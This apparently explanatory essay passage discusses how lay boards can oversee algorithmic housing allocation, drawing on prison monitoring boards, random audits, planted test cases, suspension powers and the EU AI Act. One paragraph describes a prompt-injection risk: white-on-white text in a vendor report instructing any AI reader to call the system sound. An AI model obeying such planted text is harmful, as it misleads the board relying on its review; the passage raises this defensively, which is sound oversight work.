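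Reading 30 files at ten minutes each takes a member five hours, and the monthly meeting lasts two hours. The reading can reveal faults in the system's estimates, such as a missing medical record, but it is a poor way to find a fault in the system's aim, because a system that ranks people by cost will do so in every file.

The last column of the table shows why the board must draw the sample itself. If the board asks for typical cases, even an honest clerk will probably pick complete, tidy files, and most of the errors may be in the others. The board should get a numbered list of every application and pick numbers by dice or a public lottery. Staff should hand over the list before the draw, so that nobody can remove a file after its number comes up. The board should also compare the length of the list with another count, such as applications received, because the draw cannot pick an application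 that is missing from the list.

Brazil's federal government has used public lotteries to choose which towns to audit. Avis, Ferraz and Finan reported in 2018 that a past audit reduced later corruption in a town by about 8 percent. Professional auditors did the work, so the result supports unpredictable checks but does not show that lay readers could do them.

People who review a sample of files can find faults in conduct only if they have something to compare the files with. Independent Monitoring Boards' *National Annual Report 2025* (2026), by the volunteers who monitor British prisons and immigration detention, describes missing and falsified entries in records of the care of prisoners at risk of suicide or self-harm. At Belmarsh prison in London, a one-week spot check of camera footage suggested that staff had made only half the required observations thoroughly and on time. Someone who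 read only the written records might have missed this.

### Planting cases with known answers

The housing board could plant a test case by having an analyst copy a real application, replace a stay at the county hospital with an identical stay at a hospital across the county line, and submit both versions. If the second version ranks lower, the system's estimate is faulty. Pairs like this can also show that its aim is faulty, for instance if adding a second emergency visit moves an applicant up the list but adding a second year of sleeping rough does not.

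The agency must help run the test and remove the false applicants before one of them is offered a flat, so somebody there will know about the test and may tell others. The software may also detect a test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. People also behave differently when they expect an inspection. Independent Monitoring Boards report "enormous efforts to repair estates" before prison inspections, and say that some young offender institutions temporarily opened disused areas when senior leaders visited.

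Testers also find only the problems they think to plant. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) describes a small model that learns how people think scarce humanitarian aid should be shared. The true values behind real people's opinions are unknown, so Nowak invented a population with known values and biases, generated 5.6 million sessions from it, and checked whether the model recovered what he had planted. It passed all 16 checks, although Nowak says two were weaker than their titles suggest. The model has not yet learned from any real answers, and real people may disagree in ways the invented ones did not.

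A board can also use planted cases to test itself. If an analyst slips 20 files with known errors into the members' pile and they spot six, *d* is about 0.3. But with only 20 files, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.54, which would put the board's chance of catching a bad ranking among 270 files between 28 and 77 percent.

### Outcome tables, calculators and complaints

Once an agency records which group each person belongs to, each new table of outcomes by group takes little work to produce. But chance alone can make a group stand out. If a board compares 20 groups, and each has a 5 percent chance of looking unusual by luck, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will. Before accusing anyone, the board should check whether the same group stands out again next quarter.

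A local board may also see only part of a misallocation. In 2025, monitors at some medium-security prisons reported that prisoners approved for open prisons could not get a transfer, while monitors at some open prisons reported so many empty beds that the prison could not work properly.

Boards can pool their findings. Prisoners' Advice Service's *IMB criticizes ‘seismic’ budget cuts in prison education* (2026) describes a letter to the prisons minister with findings from 60 boards. Of the boards that could get a percentage from their prison, 61 percent reported education cuts of more than 35 percent. Independent Monitoring Boards' *IMB National Chair writes to the Minister for Prisons expressing concerns* (2025) summarises an earlier letter that combined boards' findings with official data to show that staff used force disproportionately on black, Muslim, disabled and young adult prisoners.

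A public calculator, like the one that showed a British liver patient how heavily age counted, costs little to run once the formula is published. It can reveal faults in the aim and the estimate, but not a blank field in a real person's file, and applicants may learn from it which answers raise their scores. Building one requires knowing how the system works. *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025), a guide to AI in American welfare programmes, reports that agencies sometimes refuse to disclose this because they consider it protected intellectual property.

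Complaints and appeals can reveal any kind of fault, and the person complaining often knows something that is not in the file. But many people never complain. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban say that benefit claimants often do not know an algorithm was involved, receive vague or contradictory notices, and have no lawyer. When claimants do appeal, hearing officers often defer to the algorithm, so a low rate of successful appeals is weak evidence that the system works.

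Detained people face similar obstacles. At Brook House, an immigration removal centre near London, many did not know that a monitoring board existed or how to complain to it, and some did not think it was independent, according to the Brook House Inquiry's *Inspection and monitoring*. Anne Owers, who chaired the monitoring boards nationally for more than five years, says that people in immigration detention may fear that a complaint will harm their case. Language can also be a barrier. Davies (2025), a later national chair, told a parliamentary committee that prisoners at Swansea had to ask for a complaint form in Welsh, which made complaining harder and less confidential.

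A board should compare the number of appeals per 1,000 decisions in each group. If people under 25 never appeal, a member should go and ask some of them why. When the Covid lockdowns stopped its members from visiting, Owers's organisation set up a free phone line within two months.

### Registers and paid analysts

An algorithm register, like the one that lists Amsterdam's Smart Check, helps a board learn that a system exists. A good entry also describes what the system predicts, which may reveal that it has the wrong aim, but the entry won't show whether the predictions are right. Registers cost little, but they rely on agencies to fill them in. The Guardian reported in November 2024 that no Whitehall department had registered a use of AI since the British government made registration compulsory. Departments have since added entries.

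The best time for a board to ask questions is before the agency signs a contract, while the agency can still back out without losing money. Pitt Cyber's *AI Community Resources* offers a toolkit of questions that residents can ask before an agency decides to buy an algorithm.

A board will sometimes need a statistician to test the answers it gets. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban warn that claimants usually cannot afford experts, that experts may not have time to study a system before the deadline, and that even experts cannot assess some systems. A standing board can at least hire an expert before a crisis and give that person access year after year. The expert can look for faults in the estimate and, if the logs have not been altered, in conduct.

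Who pays the analyst matters. Duflo and colleagues tested this with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, in a study published in 2013. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who systematically reported pollution just below the legal limit, though it was often higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the limit, and the factories then polluted less. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it does not show how much the central fund alone achieved. Still, a housing board would be unwise to let the department choose its analyst.

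### An AI assistant for the board

An AI assistant could read all 3,000 housing files every month at a small cost. It could list blank fields, find applicants whose circumstances match but whose ranks differ, and turn the department's report into questions for the next meeting. Members could look up each blank field themselves instead of trusting the assistant's verdicts, so it would be most useful for finding faults in the estimate.

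The assistant may miss the same errors as the system it checks. Suppose that 20 of the month's 30 bad rankings happened because the county has no records from one clinic. An assistant that reads the same records will miss all 20. If it catches eight of the other ten, it finds only 27 percent of the bad rankings. It might still have caught 80 percent of the planted errors in a test, if the testers didn't think to include errors caused by the clinic's missing records. The board would see the eight problems the assistant found and might not look for more.

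Buying the assistant from a different company may not help. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), a comparison of more than 350 models, found that on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but the most accurate models also tended to share errors, even when different companies had built them.

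An assistant with different evidence should help the board more than one built on a different model. The board could give its assistant the clinic's own appointment totals, and keep reading a random sample itself to see what the assistant misses. It could also have two assistants argue opposite sides of a disputed ranking, since people in experiments made better judgments after a debate than after advice from one AI.

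The documents an assistant reads can also mislead it. A vendor's report might include a sentence, perhaps hidden in white text on a white page, that instructs any AI reading it to call the system sound. The department should therefore not choose or configure the assistant, and the board should be able to see the assistant's instructions.

### What prison monitors are allowed to see

A board needs records to use most of these tools, and agencies do not always hand them over. Every prison in England and Wales has an Independent Monitoring Board, made up of unpaid members of the public, with about the strongest rights of access of any lay board. These boards oversee people and buildings rather than machines, but their experience shows what such access can achieve.

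Under *The Prison Rules 1999*, board members may enter any part of the prison at any time and interview any prisoner out of the sight and hearing of officers. They may read the prison's records, except those about covert surveillance. Each board must normally meet once a month, send somebody to visit between meetings, hear any prisoner's complaint, and report abuse to the justice secretary immediately. It also writes an annual report. But this part of the rules does not let a board give the governor orders, and it does not require ministers to answer.

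In 2025 the 133 boards, which also cover immigration detention, had 1,030 members, who made 37,870 visits, or more than five per board each week. Davies thought this was too much for some boards. New recruits expect to make two or three visits a month, and those who join a board that expects daily visits often leave. She also warned that too much monitoring "risks blurring the line between oversight and management".

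The visits do uncover problems that official figures would not show. In one prison, monitors found what the annual report calls alarming under-reporting of the use of PAVA, an incapacitating spray. But in immigration detention, officials sometimes delayed or refused to provide information to which the boards were entitled. A housing board with a right to records should therefore also have a deadline for receiving them and a quick way to enforce it.

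### Whether anyone acts on the findings

The boards say that officials seldom act on their most serious findings. In Independent Monitoring Boards' *A system stuck in decline* (2026), Jane Leech, the interim national chair, says their "warnings are heard but too rarely acted upon". Boards had already reported many of the worst problems in the 2025 report over the previous decade. Prison Reform Trust's *PRT comment* (2026) also says that ministers and the prison service have too often "noted and ignored" the warnings.

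Ministers replied the day the report came out. Timpson and Richards (2026), in *Publication of the IMB National Annual Report 2025*, acknowledged most of the concerns and listed government plans, including 14,000 more prison places by 2031. They credited the boards with contributing to one completed change, clearer rules on looking after prisoners' property. Most of the other measures concern money, staffing and overcrowding, which no board could have fixed. The government might have adopted the same plans without hearing from one.

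Small local problems should be easier to fix. Owers says members can report a concern straight away to the people running a prison, which can make a difference "in real time". That is plausible, but she was describing her own organisation. A complaint from the board at Low Newton, a women's prison, went less well. In November 2025 the board wrote to a senior official in the prisoner transport service about women who had arrived after many hours in vans shared with men, some of whom verbally abused them, and without proper access to a toilet. The reply dealt mainly with whether the contractors were meeting their performance targets.

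A housing board could easily get a similar reply. If it reported that young people were being passed over, the department might answer that the vendor had processed 99 percent of applications on time.

### A duty to answer and a power to suspend

The Prison Reform Trust, which campaigns on prison conditions, wants a law requiring ministers to answer the boards promptly and report on the changes they have agreed to make. Such a duty costs little, and for a housing board it could require the department to answer each finding in writing within 30 days, say whether it accepts the finding, and give either a reason for refusing or a date for fixing the problem. The patient group that warned about the five-year limit in the liver score had no right to an answer. The department could still give empty answers, so the board should publish its findings and the replies side by side, along with the dates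 the department missed.

If a fault is serious, the board may need to stop the machine during an investigation. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban define human oversight as real power over a system, including the power to suspend it or end its use. In Oakland, only the elected council can stop a system, although the law can force an automatic shutdown in some cases.

In American medical research, federal rules let ethics boards with lay members suspend a study that causes unexpected serious harm. At least one member must not be a scientist, and at least one must have no other tie to the institution. But scientists often hold most of the seats, and a study can usually be delayed more easily than housing for someone who needs a home.

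Before using the power, the housing board would have to weigh the harm of stopping. Let *f* be the chance that the suspected fault is real, *H* the harm it would do before the next meeting, and *C* the harm of using a cruder method in the meantime. The board should suspend the system if

*f* × *H* > *C*

If the fault would put 50 people in the wrong place this month, and ranking by waiting time instead would misplace 10, the board should suspend the system if it thinks the fault is more than 20 percent likely. Nobody will know these numbers exactly, but members can debate them.

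The law should name in advance a cruder method for allocating flats during a suspension. Otherwise the department can say that a suspension would leave flats empty, and the board will hesitate to order one. A suspension could also end after 60 days unless the elected council renews it. This would limit the damage from a mistaken suspension and leave the final decision with people whom voters can remove.

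### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act (2024) classes some AI systems as high-risk. Nowak points out that these include systems that public authorities, or others acting for them, use to judge whether people are eligible for essential benefits and services. A system that a charity uses for its own clients falls outside that category unless the charity is acting for an authority.

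Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, reject or reverse an output, and stop the system safely. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

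Article 27 requires public bodies, and private ones that provide public services, to assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before they first use most kinds of high-risk system. The assessment must cover who is likely to be affected, what harm the system might do, how people will oversee it, and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how to complain. They must then send the results to a regulator. Public authorities must also register their use of these systems in an EU database, with a summary of the assessment, which a lay board could read and question.

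None of these articles requires a lay board. The Act's preamble suggests that organisations could consult representatives of the people affected, but they do not have to. An agency could meet Article 14 by having trained caseworkers supervise the system.

All three articles were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone that date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as deciding who is eligible for benefits. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make systems already in use comply with the Act.

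### Keeping the board independent

A board with good access can still become too friendly with the people it oversees. In 2017 the BBC programme *Panorama* broadcast undercover footage of staff abusing detainees at Brook House, a detention centre that the security company G4S ran for the Home Office. The centre's monitoring board had not noticed the abuse. The Brook House Inquiry's *Over-reliance on external organisations* concludes that the board did too little to look for mistreatment and had grown too close to the Home Office and G4S.

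Capture was probably not the only reason the board missed the abuse. The Brook House Inquiry's *Independent Monitoring Boards* says that members had frequently raised other concerns, including the use of handcuffs and waist restraints. Professional inspectors missed the abuse too. The Inquiry's *D.11 Inspection and monitoring* says that no monitoring body is likely to see such events directly, and that monitors should look for less obvious signs. A housing board is just as unlikely to see somebody falsify a record, but it could notice that one office never records a missed phone call.

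Choosing a board's members by lot keeps the agency it oversees from picking its own critics. The German-speaking region of Belgium has had a permanent citizens' council since 2019. Its 24 members serve for 18 months and come from earlier citizens' assemblies, which the region fills by lot. The council chooses topics for new assemblies, and the regional parliament must give reasons if it rejects an assembly's proposals. The political theorist Samuel Bagg argued in 2024 that randomly chosen citizens are well suited to overseeing officials because powerful groups cannot influence who is chosen. But most people invited decline, so organisers usually hold a second draw among the volunteers to match the population by age, sex and education. New members also depend on whoever briefs them, and a board's permanent staff could end up running it.

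Fixed terms limit how long members have to grow comfortable. Porto Alegre dropped its term limits for budget councillors, and one scholar later complained of community oligarchies, although that is thin evidence. Prison monitors serve for three years, but ministers can reappoint them, so a member who wants to stay has a reason to be agreeable. A single longer term would remove that reason, but the board would lose experienced members, so it should replace only some of them each year. Members also need protection from dismissal during their term. The prison rules list the grounds on which the justice secretary may remove a monitor, but one of them is unsatisfactory performance, which the justice secretary judges.

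Someone outside the agency should appoint the board's members. The justice secretary is responsible for prisons and also appoints their monitors. According to *Interim Independent Monitoring Boards National Chair appointed*, the same minister agreed to Leech's appointment as interim national chair, for less than nine months. Leech still criticised the government bluntly, so appointment by the overseen department does not always silence a monitor. The rules bar anyone with an interest in a prison's supply contracts from joining its board. A housing board should likewise bar anyone with a stake in the company that supplies the allocation software.

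A separate budget lets a board hire its own help. Raab (2016), in *Independent Monitoring Boards*, told parliament that the prison boards' support staff were civil servants based in the Ministry of Justice, the department responsible for prisons. Owers complained that the boards' national structure had no basis in law. The ministry now plans to merge the boards with the professional prison inspectorate and the volunteers who monitor court cells. *Prison watchdog merger spells the end for Independent Monitoring Boards* (2026), an article from the prisoners' newspaper *Inside Time*, attributes the plan to a drive to cut costs and reports that it will need new legislation. A budget protected by law would be little help to a board that cannot find members. The boards already had 700 vacancies, and the one at Manchester had published no annual report for three years because it had too few members.

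American community health centres give lay members more control than any of these boards. To receive a federal grant, a centre must normally have a governing board on which patients hold at least 51 percent of the seats. The board approves the budget, decides which services to offer, and hires and dismisses the chief executive. No more than half the other members may earn over a tenth of their income from the health care industry. Nearly 1,400 centres work under these rules, so a patient majority is workable on a large scale.

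However, the patients on these boards are often not typical. Brad Wright, a health policy researcher, reported in 2013 that only a minority of board members resembled the centres' usual patients, most of whom have low incomes. Interviews with 30 board members confirmed large social and economic gaps between patient members and other patients. In another study, Wright found that centres with a larger share of patients on the board had weaker finances. Patient members may have managed money badly, or they may have chosen to spend more on care.

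A housing board could meet a 51 percent rule with five financially comfortable tenants and nobody who had ever been homeless. The county could reserve some seats for people who were recently on the waiting list, draw those members by lot, and pay them so that they don't lose wages by reading 30 files a month.
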